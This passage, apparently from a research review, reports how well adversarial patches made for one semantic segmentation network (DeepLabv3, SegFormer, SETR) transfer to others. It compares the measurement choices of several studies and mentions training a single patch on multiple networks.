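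In the main experiments, the patch had a success rate of 88 to 96% against the network it was made for. The next table gives the transfer results in percent, averaged over the three scenarios, with higher numbers meaning better transfer. It treats the rows as surrogates, as Jiang and colleagues do in their depth estimation results.

| Surrogate | DeepLabv3 | SegFormer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | – | 35 | 33 |
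| SegFormer | 32 | – | 58 |
| SETR | 24 | 50 | – |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the two transformers were clearly more vulnerable to each other's patches than to DeepLabv3's, unlike SegFormer and Mask2Former in Park and colleagues' experiments. Transfer between DeepLabv3 and SegFormer was about equal in both directions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that patches transfer better between networks built from the same basic module.

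The difference from Shekhar and colleagues' results is plausibly due to what each study measured. The SwitchPatch covers the stop sign, and the attack only has to change the sign's labels. Shekhar and colleagues scored the whole image, where most pixels lay far from the patch, and subtracted the effect of a random patch. Jiang and colleagues ran no such control, but a random patch would be unlikely to produce the required labels both with and without the cone.

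An obvious response to the failures Shekhar and colleagues found is to train a patch on more than one network. *OmniPatch* (2026) adds a convolutional surrogate when training a single patch intended to work on any image, and reports that the patch is effective against both transformer and convolutional segmenters.
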